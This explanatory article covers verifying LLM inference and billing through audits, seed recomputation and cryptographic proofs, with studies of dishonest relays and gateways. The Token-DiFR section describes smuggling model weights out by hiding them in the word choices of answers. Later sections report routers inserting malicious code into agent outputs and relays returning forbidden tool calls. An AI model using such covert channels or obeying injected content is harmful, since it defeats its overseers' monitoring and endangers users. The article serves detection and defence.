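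### Zero-retention contracts

Some business customers don't want the provider to keep anything. Under OpenAI's zero-retention contracts, the company never logs requests or answers, so the 2025 preservation order didn't affect these customers. The arrangement covers only particular addresses of OpenAI's service, and requests that the developer's software sends to other addresses fall under the ordinary retention rules.

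The contract covers only the provider. The developer and the gateway may still keep every claimant's file, so an office that reads "zero retention" in a sales brochure should ask which companies the term covers. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, the provider's contract doesn't excuse the developer from keeping its own logs.

Zero retention rules out checks that require the provider to have kept the text. In June, the provider can't look up the response identifier for claim 0613 and produce the response. An investigator in METR's position would find no transcripts. A gateway's receipt or a notary's statement still works because it is created during the exchange. The provider can also sign its own commitments, send the signature with the answer and then delete the text. A provider that charges by the token still has to keep some count for billing.

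The customer then has to keep the text, the salt and the signed evidence, because the provider can't supply another copy in June.

The customer can't confirm from outside that the provider deleted the text. A signed statement that the provider kept nothing is only a promise, and copying data leaves no mark on the original. Remote attestation gives stronger assurance, but only if it covers every server that handles the readable text.

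A provider can even run a model on a request that it can't read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to check which model the provider ran. The customer mixes a few test tokens into the encrypted request at random positions. A trusted party has already calculated how the promised model responds to those tokens. Because the provider can't tell which tokens are the test, it can't run the right model on them and a cheaper one on the rest. The method requires a model whose weights are public, and the encryption slows the model down a lot, so for now it can't replace an ordinary zero-retention contract with a commercial provider.

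## Checking which model answered and how many tokens it used

The record of claim 0613 lists model-a-2026-01-15 because the provider's server sent that name back with the answer. If the provider had used a cheaper model, its server could have sent the same name, and every hash and signature in the record would still match.

A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized copy of the promised one, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Both need fewer processors. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, add that a provider may also send requests to another version when the promised one is overloaded, without meaning to cheat anyone. Companies between the customer and the provider can also substitute models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic post that mentions routing services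 that secretly do this to cut costs. Whatever the motive, if the benefits office tested model-a on old claims before approving it, it can learn little from those tests about a substitute.

The checks differ mainly in how much help they need from the provider. Anyone can send questions to a service and study the answers. To recompute an answer, a verifier needs the model's weights and the random numbers used to generate it. Mathematical proofs and audits of internal values require the provider to change its systems.

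### Testing the service from outside

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their quantized copies such questions, 500 times each. The models named at most their family and maker, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or quantization, they gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to pose as Meta's LLaMA also often made other models give the wrong name.

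A program can learn to tell models apart by the style of their answers. In earlier work, such programs identified the right model about 98% of the time when the models were unrelated, and about 80% of the time when one was a larger version of the other. Cai and colleagues trained programs of this kind on 10,000 answers from each version of a model. The programs distinguished the original from a quantized copy with 49% to 52% accuracy, which is no better than chance.

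An auditor can also compare the frequencies of different answers. Suppose model-a recommends rejecting a certain test claim 80% of the time and approving it 20% of the time, while a cheap substitute rejects it 60% of the time. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of model-a and from the service, and calculates how often two answers agree:

```
two answers from model-a:       0.8² + 0.2²            = 0.68
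two answers from the service:   0.6² + 0.4²            = 0.52
one answer from each:           0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4  = 0.56

distance = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08
```

If the service used model-a, any distance between the two sets of answers would be due to chance. To estimate how large a distance chance alone can produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates the distance each time. For longer answers, the test counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

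A dishonest provider can defeat this test by cheating less often. If it uses the substitute for one request in five, the service rejects the test claim 76% of the time and the distance falls to 0.0032, a twenty-fifth of what it was. Cai and colleagues found the same weakness with real models. When a quantized copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test usually failed to detect the quantized copy even when it supplied all the answers.

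Exam scores are no better for detecting quantization. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

Even with randomness switched off, an honest service's answers may not match those of a trusted copy of the model word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this comparison with 100 questions and two models, and the services' answers never matched their own exactly. This does not prove that the services were cheating, because different software and processors round numbers differently, and one changed word can alter everything after it.

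Log probabilities show how likely the model considered each token, and they reveal much smaller differences than the text does. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so this method doesn't work for models whose weights are secret. Only some services return log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic didn't return any.

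The office could at least send the same invented claims every month and keep the answers. A large shift in the answers would show that something had changed, but not whether the provider had swapped the model, updated it or altered its instructions. The office would probably not notice if the provider quantized model-a for a fifth of requests.

### Token counts on the bill

The provider also counts the tokens it charges for. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. "Payslips" might be two tokens, "pay" and "slips", or four, "p", "ay", "sl" and "ips". A provider that generated two tokens but reported four would double the charge for that word, and the text of the answer would be the same.

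If a provider added 10% to each answer's output token count, the office's developer would not notice it on the bill. At $10 per million output tokens, the extra charge for 1,040 claims a month, at 184 output tokens each, would be about 19 cents. On a billion similar answers, the provider would take in an extra $184,000.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a way to detect this in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025). For each answer, the auditor takes the text and estimates how many tokens the model uses on average to write it. The estimate depends on the model's own probabilities, so the auditor needs access to those. The excess E is the reported number of tokens minus this estimate. The auditor then updates a running score, M:

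```
M_0 = 1
M_i = M_(i−1) × (1 + λ_i × E_i)
```

M is like the money held by a gambler who keeps betting that the provider overcharges. The auditor must fix the stake, λ, before seeing the next answer. An honest provider sometimes reports more tokens than the average and sometimes fewer, so the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect a profit. M starts at 1 and can't go below zero, and a standard result in probability shows that fair bets then have at most a 5% chance of ever raising it to 20. An auditor who accuses the provider when M reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one.

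Suppose λ is 0.1 and the provider adds two tokens to every answer. M then grows by a factor of 1.2 each time and passes 20 at the 17th answer. If an honest provider is two tokens over on one answer and two under on the next, M is multiplied by 1.2 and then by 0.8, so it shrinks by 4% over the pair. The auditor can check M after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without choosing the number of answers beforehand.

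This audit uses text that the customer has received. But *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some providers charge for reasoning that the model writes before its answer and that the customer never sees. Nobody outside the provider can recount tokens in text they don't have, so checking that part of the bill requires one of the methods below.

### Recomputing an answer with the same random numbers

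A verifier that has the model can run it again, but may get a different answer because the software picks each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the verifier knows the seed, it can predict which token the software should have picked.

Suppose the model is about to state its recommendation on claim 0613. It gives "approve" a probability of 0.30, "reject" 0.55, and "documents", a request for more papers, 0.15. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so "approve" covers 0 to 0.30, "reject" covers 0.30 to 0.85, and "documents" covers the rest. The random number generated from the seed is 0.62, so the software picks "reject".

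The verifier's processor rounds slightly differently and gives "approve" a probability of 0.31, but the random number, 0.62, still selects "reject". A cheaper model might have given "approve" a probability of 0.70, and 0.62 would then have selected "approve". Without the seed, the verifier would know only that both words were plausible. Rounding could change the result if the random number were 0.305, so an occasional mismatch close to a boundary doesn't prove that a different model answered.

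Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, scores these mismatches over a whole answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, report that after 300 tokens it could distinguish the original model almost perfectly from a copy quantized to four bits per weight. The answer to claim 0613 has 184 tokens, so two answers of that length would be enough. The provider doesn't need to send extra data with its answers. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once and work faster than the original server, by three to ten times according to Rinberg and colleagues.

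Their own paper uses the method to protect a model's weights from theft. An attacker who controls a provider's server could smuggle out the weights by hiding them in the choice of words in ordinary answers. A separate, better-protected server recomputes the answers and flags words that the model would not have produced with the given seed. For a one-terabyte model on a system that sends out one terabyte a day, they estimate that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

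The method assumes that the log contains every output exactly as it left the server. If a compromised server sends "reject" to the developer and writes "approve" in the log, the verifier will recompute "approve" and find nothing wrong. If the server leaves an answer out of the log, nobody will recompute that answer. Something outside the server therefore has to record the outgoing answers. In the benefits case, the gateway's receipts could do this.

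The seed should also be chosen by someone other than the provider, or at least fixed before the request arrives. Otherwise, a provider that wanted a particular answer could try different seeds until one produced it. In the example, "approve" has a probability of 0.30, so this would take about three attempts on average.

The larger obstacle is that the verifier needs the weights, the full text and the seed. An outside auditor can have all three for an open model. If the weights are secret, the verifier would have to work inside the provider or be someone the provider trusts with them.

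*TOPLOC* doesn't need the seed. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the numbers the model computed internally, and the verifier runs the model over the same text and compares fingerprints. In its published tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues object that a fingerprint shows only that the promised model could have processed the text. A provider could write any answer, then run the promised model over it and send a valid fingerprint.

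### Random audits of the provider's internal values

IMMACULATE, by Guo and colleagues, lets an auditor check a secret model without seeing its weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to a high-precision version of the model. The rest happens with each request:

1. The provider answers as usual, but also records the scores from which its software picked each token. It sends a commitment to those scores along with the answer.
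2. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. It reveals who it is only after the answer and the commitment have arrived.
3. For the auditor's requests, the provider runs the committed model over the same text, following the same choices of token. It proves how far the recorded scores are from the model's.
4. The auditor flags the answer if too many tokens show a large distance.

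The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the recorded values for "approve", "reject" and "documents" are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, and the committed model gives 0.31, 0.54 and 0.15, the distance is 0.01, which is ordinary rounding. A cheap model that gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would be 0.39 away from the committed model.

In tests with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, Guo and colleagues found a distance above 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens when the server ran the original model, 1.7% when it ran an eight-bit copy, and 11% when it ran a model with 8 billion parameters. In a 184-token answer, that is an average of 0.03, 3 and 20 tokens, respectively.

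The alarm is set very cautiously to avoid accusing honest providers, so a single audit often misses a dishonest one. Across four models and three sets of questions, an audit detected a smaller substitute between 42% and 99% of the time, but an eight-bit copy only between 1.3% and 10.3% of the time. The estimated rate of false alarms is less than one in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation, because the tests covered only thousands of requests and none of the honest ones triggered the alarm.

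The formula used in the search for missing log entries also gives the number of audits needed, except that the share of requests that involve cheating is multiplied by the chance that an audit detects the cheating.

| Share of requests cheated on | Chance that an audit recognises a cheat | Audits for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 100% | about 300 |
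| 1% | 42% | about 710 |
| 1% | 1.3% | about 23,000 |
| 0.03% | 100% | about 10,000 |

The first row is Guo and colleagues' example. The figure of 300 audits for a provider that cheats on 1% of requests holds only if every audit of an affected request detects the cheating. The last row uses the share of traffic for which Anthropic planned to weaken Claude Fable 5's answers, and assumes that the auditor asks about the affected subjects as often as other customers do.

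The design assumes that a provider cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests, since cheating rarely would save little. But a provider that wanted to change the outcome of claim 0613 would need to cheat only once.

IMMACULATE should also expose inflated bills, including those for hidden reasoning, because the provider has to prove that the reported token count matches the recorded choices. The committed model would not reproduce the scores of invented steps. Guo and colleagues argue this mathematically but did not test it.

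Recording the scores slowed the provider's service by 1% or less and takes about 1 KB of storage per token, or roughly 190 MB a month for the office's answers. The audit took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. In the prototype, it ran in a secure enclave, so the auditor has to trust the chip maker. The provider may delete the recorded values after a set time unless somebody asks for an audit, so the office would have to request one for claim 0613 soon after 12 March, before the claimant had appealed.

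*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling within a computation instead. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree and opens only a few randomly chosen paths through them. With Llama-2-7B, this method cut the time to produce the evidence from minutes to milliseconds.

### How a proof can replace recomputation

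A mathematical proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given answer. The person checking it needs neither the weights nor an AI chip, and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

Running a language model mostly involves multiplying numbers and adding up the products. *Sable*, a proof system by Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai, checks such sums with a method from 1992 called sumcheck. In a toy version, the provider has committed to the formula g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and claims that its values when x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11 (0 + 3 + 2 + 6). The checker could add these four numbers itself, but a real sum may have billions of terms.

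1. The provider adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 5x + 3. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 4. The formula 5x + 3 then gives 23.
3. The provider puts x = 4 into g and sends 8 + 7y. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 8 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 23.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 5. The formula 8 + 7y gives 43, and g(4, 5) is indeed 43.

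Suppose the provider had claimed that the sum was 12. It would have had to send a false formula in the first step, such as 6x + 3. That formula gives 27 at x = 4, so the provider would have needed a second false formula to match it, such as 8 + 11y. At y = 5 this gives 63, but g(4, 5) is 43, so the checker would detect the false claim. The claim would pass only if the checker picked a random number at which a false formula and the true one give the same value. In Sable, the checker picks from about 2¹²⁴ numbers.

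The checker's work grows with the number of variables rather than the number of values in the sum, and twenty variables are enough for a million values.

The provider derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't know them before committing to its claims. Since nobody has to be online to pick them, the proof is a file that the office can store and check months later.

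Such a proof could have exposed the weakened answers from Claude Fable 5 that no receipt would have revealed. If the provider changes the instructions, the weights or the internal numbers for one request, the calculation no longer matches the published commitment. The provider could still refuse to supply a proof, but the customer would notice the refusal.

### FlashProve

Until recently, these proofs took far too long. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to generate proofs for 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model by Meta.

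In early November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens per second from the same model on a single H100, a common AI chip. The provider first spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment to the weights, which lasts for roughly 16 million requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and an 18.78 MB proof for each request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

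Producing the proofs took about 72 times as long per chip as processing the same text with ordinary software, and 94 times as long under the heaviest load. A provider is unlikely to accept this for every request, but might for a decision about someone's benefits or for a few requests chosen by an auditor.

The commitment identifies a set of weights by a long number, and someone has to confirm which model that number belongs to. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong advises customers to get the number from a trusted party other than the service they are checking. If the office tested model-a in January with proofs, it could use the number from those tests. A match in March would show that the service was still using the weights the office had approved.

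FlashProve could not have handled claim 0613, because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens and the request alone has 6,212. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights.

FlashProve's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one a provider normally runs. Ordinary AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A proof needs one exact result, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers.

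In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that the whole-number version's first choice of token differed from the usual model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 184-token answer would match at every position only about once in 400,000 tries, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched completely, which is unsurprising given these odds. An honest provider that wanted to prove its answers exactly would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

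FlashProve also fixes the decoding method. It checks whether a token is the model's first choice and does not verify tokens picked at random. By default, it checks only one token of each reply. A provider can have it check every token with no measurable difference in speed, but this option uses a looser rule that allows other choices within set limits. The office would have to read those limits before relying on a proof. A reply that somebody has cut short also passes, because the remaining part is a valid shorter reply. For example, if the model had written "reject unless the payslips are genuine", a proof for "reject" alone would be valid.

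Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype and does not maintain it. It has not announced any plan to use it for Claude.

### Longer texts and ordinary arithmetic

Two other systems from November 2026 avoid some of these limits but have different ones. Sable covers the whole reply, including the model's random choices and the point where it stops. FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Liang Song, checks the floating-point calculations that providers normally use.

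| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers | Whole numbers | Floating-point |
| What the proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply | Random samples of the work |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB | 8 MB |
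| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Designed to, but the mathematical argument is unfinished for the tested version |

Sable has proved texts of up to 16,384 tokens, so claim 0613 would fit. Proving a text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. At a similar rate, proving claim 0613 would take about two and a half minutes, and proving the office's monthly claims would cost about $100.

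A Sable proof covers the complete text the model received. If somebody had added the sentence about old payslips, the proof would not match the request the developer's software sent. The checker therefore needs to see all of the instructions, which the developer may want to keep secret. Each proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model. He recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. In one test, Sable's whole-number version of one model chose a different token from the usual version at about 14% of positions, although two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard exams.

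FlashProve-Next lets the provider run its service unchanged. After answering, the provider commits to a record of the calculation and proves that a random selection of steps is correct within the limits of rounding. It also commits in advance to its hidden instructions, so it can prove that it used them without revealing them. That would stop the provider from adding the sentence about old payslips for a single claimant, but not from including it in the committed instructions for everyone.

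According to Song (2026), the default settings of *FlashProve-Next* would let a provider skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every reply and still pass. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups. If half of the steps are wrong, each sample misses the fault with a probability of ½, and 105 samples all miss it with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The probability needs to be this low because the provider derives the selection by hashing its own record, and could keep changing the record until it got a selection that missed the fault. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below 1 in 2⁴⁰, which requires about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴ per attempt.

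Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the cost to about 6.6 times as much. Even a 10% tolerance would not protect the claimant from a single changed word. The recommendation on claim 0613 may depend on one token out of 184, or about 0.5%. Song says the system isn't designed to catch such small changes. It is better at detecting a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model.

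Song's main test used a model less than 1/600 the size of FlashProve's and took 450 seconds to produce one proof. In separate tests, Song measured rounding errors in more than 3.8 million pieces of honest calculation from five models, and the system wrongly rejected none.

### Errors in proof software

A program that checks proofs can have a fault even when the mathematics behind them is correct. Errors in proof software have allowed people to construct valid-looking proofs of false statements. Such errors are hard to notice because honest proofs still pass.

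The arithmetic in proof systems can let a wrong number pass the check. These systems use numbers that start again from zero at a certain point, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 gives 2. If the checker only compares positions on the clock, a dishonest provider can replace the model's 9 with a 2 and continue the calculation with the wrong number. Sable's numbers start again at about 2.1 billion, which a language model's sums could exceed, so the proof also has to show that every value stays within its limits.

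The same property can hide false entries. Sable checks that many values belong to a permitted list by adding up a fraction for each value. On the seven-hour clock, the fractions for seven copies of a forbidden value add up to zero, so the check misses them. A long text in Sable involves about 700 billion such checks, far more than the 2.1 billion at which its numbers start again. Solberg therefore splits the checks into groups too small for this to happen.

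Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line, to verify the design of FlashProve. It also wrote a slow checker in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the C++ version all describe the same system. Somebody still has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express what a customer wants to know.

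The office should store the proof file itself, not just a note that the proof passed in March. If someone fixes a fault in the checker in May, the office can then recheck the old proofs with the fixed version before the appeal in June.

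## Checking whether the intermediary can be trusted

Mathematical proofs are still too slow or too restricted for most commercial services, so the benefits office will probably rely on a gateway or a notary for its evidence. That company can be dishonest or careless too. A gateway that reads the request for claim 0613 on its way to the provider has at least five ways to do harm:

| What the gateway could do | Example | What might reveal it |
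|---|---|---|
| Change the text | It adds the sentence about old payslips | The provider's signature, or a notary on the gateway's own connection |
| Store the text | An employee copies the doctor's letter | Probably nothing |
| Misroute the request | It uses a cheaper model than model-a | Repeated comparison with the provider's own service |
| Miscount the tokens | It reports 7,000 input tokens instead of 6,212 | The same request, sent straight to the provider |
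| Invent an exchange | It signs a receipt for a request nobody sent | The provider's list of response identifiers |

The last check may not be available. Xie and colleagues report that many of these gateways hold a pool of accounts with each provider and pick one for every request. The provider's records then list the gateway's account, not the developer's, so the office can't compare them with the log unless the gateway cooperates. A gateway that uses the developer's own account doesn't cause this problem.

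The gateway could also collude with one side. Suppose the developer regrets its March request. In June, the gateway signs a new receipt for a version of the request that includes the payslips, and dates it 12 March. If the office kept the original receipt, it now has two contradictory receipts signed by the gateway, which are good evidence against the gateway. But if the gateway and the developer agreed on the false version in March, there is only one receipt, and it looks genuine.

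The office might also collude with the gateway, which it pays. The office would sometimes benefit from a record showing that the claimant never sent the payslips, so the claimant has reason to worry.

A notary can't read the text, so the main way it could cheat is to give the developer its share of the session key too early, which would let the developer forge an answer.

### Tests of 20 relays

Most published measurements concern relays, gateways that resell access to other companies' models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more.

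The team started with 96 questions and chose 25 for each model. The real model had to answer each chosen question correctly in at least two of three tries, and at least two of three cheaper models had to get it wrong just as often. In October 2026 the researchers asked the relays each question five times, asked the official service the same questions, and compared the shares of correct answers.

The researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten because their answers differed from the official model's. At one relay, "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model. They flagged another relay for a gap of 5.6 percentage points.

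The sample is too small for seven against two to be clear evidence that price matters. If price made no difference and nine of the 20 relays were flagged regardless, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold. A stricter way of counting gave seven against one and p = 0.02, but Wu and colleagues added it after the first test had missed the threshold, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence. They also enlarged the sample after seeing the results of a pilot with four cheap relays.

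A flag doesn't prove that the relay used another model. In an early pilot, Claude Opus 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, but only 6 when its instructions told it to say so if it didn't know. A relay that uses the right model but adds its own instructions could lower the score in the same way.

A relay that the test doesn't flag may still be substituting cheaper models. The researchers mixed answers from cheaper models into genuine ones to measure how much substitution the test would catch. The test always raised a flag when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, replaced a quarter of Astra's answers, the test raised a flag only 4% of the time, and 78% of the time when Luna replaced half. These figures probably overstate how much the test would catch in practice, because the researchers used the same cheaper models to help choose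 the questions.

### Planted content, forbidden tools and extra tokens

Wu and colleagues also checked whether relays had inserted content into answers. They asked for code and installation instructions, and used software to screen 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. The software flagged 91, all of which the researchers judged harmless. If the responses were independent and the screening missed nothing, the true rate of such insertions is probably below 0.09%. But the requests contained no passwords or long conversations, and the researchers never ran the commands, so the test would have missed an attack that waits for any of these.

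The researchers sent requests that offered the model a tool but explicitly told the model not to use it. Four relays returned 30 calls to that tool anyway, 24 of them from a single relay. The official services returned none, and neither did the relays when the team tested them again. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a relay inserted the calls, lost the instruction or translated the answer badly. Whatever the cause, the remedy for the office is for the developer's software to reject any tool call it didn't permit.

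Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official service reported 36 input tokens and two relays reported 4,416, of which 4,224 were "cached", meaning text that the service had already processed and bills at a lower rate.

One explanation is that these relays put several pages of their own instructions in front of every request. The largest surplus came from a relay whose answers suggested that it wraps requests in a coding tool's instructions. The other explanation is that the relays reported more tokens than they used. Wu and colleagues can't say which explanation is right, but either is bad for the office. An extra 4,200 tokens of instructions would be about two thirds as long as the whole request for claim 0613, and a receipt signed by the relay need not include them.

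On six relays, the researchers could read their account balance before and after the tests. All six had deducted exactly what the reported tokens cost at the listed prices, so an ordinary check of the invoice wouldn't have raised suspicion. One of the six was also among the five relays with large surpluses, so its customers do pay for the extra tokens. The researchers had no balance readings for the other four, so it is unknown whether their customers pay too.

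### What changed on a second test

The team repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later for 35 of the 36 original pairs of relay and model. Nine pairs were flagged both times and 19 were never flagged. Of the other seven, five were flagged only the first time and two only the second.

Some of these changes probably mean little. Three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than nine percentage points, small enough for a few different answers to add or remove a flag. Using one statistical correction for all pairs in each round also reduces the number of changes from seven to six. But two large gaps, of 18 and 24 points, almost disappeared, and one relay that had matched the official GPT-6 Astra fell 25 points behind it. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature in the second round, that relay sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said the prize had not been awarded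 yet. It may have started sending part of its traffic to an older model.

Wu and colleagues did not test the official service against itself in the same way, so nobody knows how many verdicts would change even if the relays stayed the same. The study also leaves out relays that require cryptocurrency, a large deposit or a language other than English, and all requests came from the United States. An office can't look up its own supplier, because the researchers don't name the relays.

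### Other measurements of resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models in countries where the provider doesn't offer it. These services use their own accounts with the provider and don't disclose how requests reach it. The researchers searched the published code of papers from two major conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used language models over the internet relied on such a service. They then traced the services' web addresses to other projects, which led them to 17 services and 187 papers that used them.

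The figure of 17 shows how widespread the services are, not how many cheat. Zhang and colleagues tested only three of them in depth, with eight models each. A fingerprint test based on the style of the answers failed to confirm the advertised model in 11 of these 24 cases (45.83%). In trials on models the researchers had set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged correctly labeled models 3% of the time. At that rate, false alarms would account for about one of the 11 failures.

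All three shadow services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official service. On a question about a patient in labour with heavy bleeding, the official service chose the right answer all three times, while the shadow services all chose the same wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services use the real model but cut the reasoning it does before answering, which saves money.

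Price didn't predict the loss of accuracy in this study, although 24 cases from three sellers are too few to rule out a modest effect. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its answers resembled those of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* also varied widely. Another fingerprint test recognised GPT-5 97% of the time on the official service, and between 13% and 97% of the time on the gateways that offered it. In a test of memory, the researchers told GPT-4o a preference early in a conversation, changed it halfway and asked about it at the end. At the 24th message, the official service passed in all five runs, while one gateway passed in one of them. Eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices and token counts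 implied, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more.

Agents are the most exposed users because they may carry out whatever instructions come back. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free relays, which they call routers. A small number, nearly all of them free, inserted malicious code into answers, and a few did so only under certain conditions, which a short test could miss. A larger number used access keys that the researchers had planted. Wu and colleagues found no planted content in 3,332 responses, but this doesn't contradict those results because they tested paid services with harmless requests. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that the count of bad routers doesn't show what happened to agents that received the altered answers.

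### Why a notary is a different case

None of these studies tested a notary or an appointed auditor, and the failure rates they report are a poor guide to either. A reseller earns the difference between what the customer pays and what the model costs, so it earns more if it swaps in a cheaper model. A notary doesn't choose the model and earns nothing from a cheaper one. It would cheat for other reasons, such as a bribe from the developer or the fear of losing its business.

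The resellers were also unusually hard to hold responsible. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed before the researchers finished writing. A company that signs a contract with a public office is easier to hold responsible, because it has a name, an address and something to lose.

The gateway that signs receipts reads the traffic and could do everything in the table above, but the office pays it to record requests, not to supply a model. If it uses the developer's own account with the provider, it doesn't pay for the tokens, so it has little to gain from substituting another model. Zhang and colleagues exclude gateways of this kind from their definition of shadow APIs.

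These resellers were hard to catch because their customers mostly received plausible answers and invoices that added up. A bad notary would be even harder to catch, because it produces signatures that almost nobody will examine until there is an appeal.

### Who pays the recorder

Credit-rating agencies are the usual cautionary example. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. An agency that hesitated to give the top rating lost customers immediately, because banks could go to a more compliant competitor. The penalty for a lenient rating came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that AI auditors would end up in the same position.

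Scholl was replying to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. Under Freedman's proposal, the government sets safety standards and licenses private organisations to check whether AI companies meet them. Companies that take part gain some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that fails to ensure they meet the standards can lose its licence. Freedman hopes this will separate the technical facts from the politics. Scholl expects the verifiers to compete on speed and price and to do the minimum the government requires.

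Companies couldn't shop around for an auditor if someone else assigned one at random. Scholl notes that reformers discussed this for rating agencies, but that it would remove the competition meant to make Freedman's verifiers improve their methods. A reader of the article added that rating agencies could at least read every loan in the bundle they were rating, whereas even an honest AI auditor understands only part of a model.

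The comparison with rating agencies is weaker for a company that only records requests. A bank can press for a better rating because a rating is an opinion, but anyone with the text of a request can check whether the receipt matches it. Random assignment would also do less harm here, because signing hashes correctly doesn't require much innovation. The recorder still faces pressure when it has to use judgement, such as when deciding whether to report that its largest customer is missing an hour of entries. Punishment is also just as delayed, since a false record from March may not matter until an appeal in June, if it ever does.

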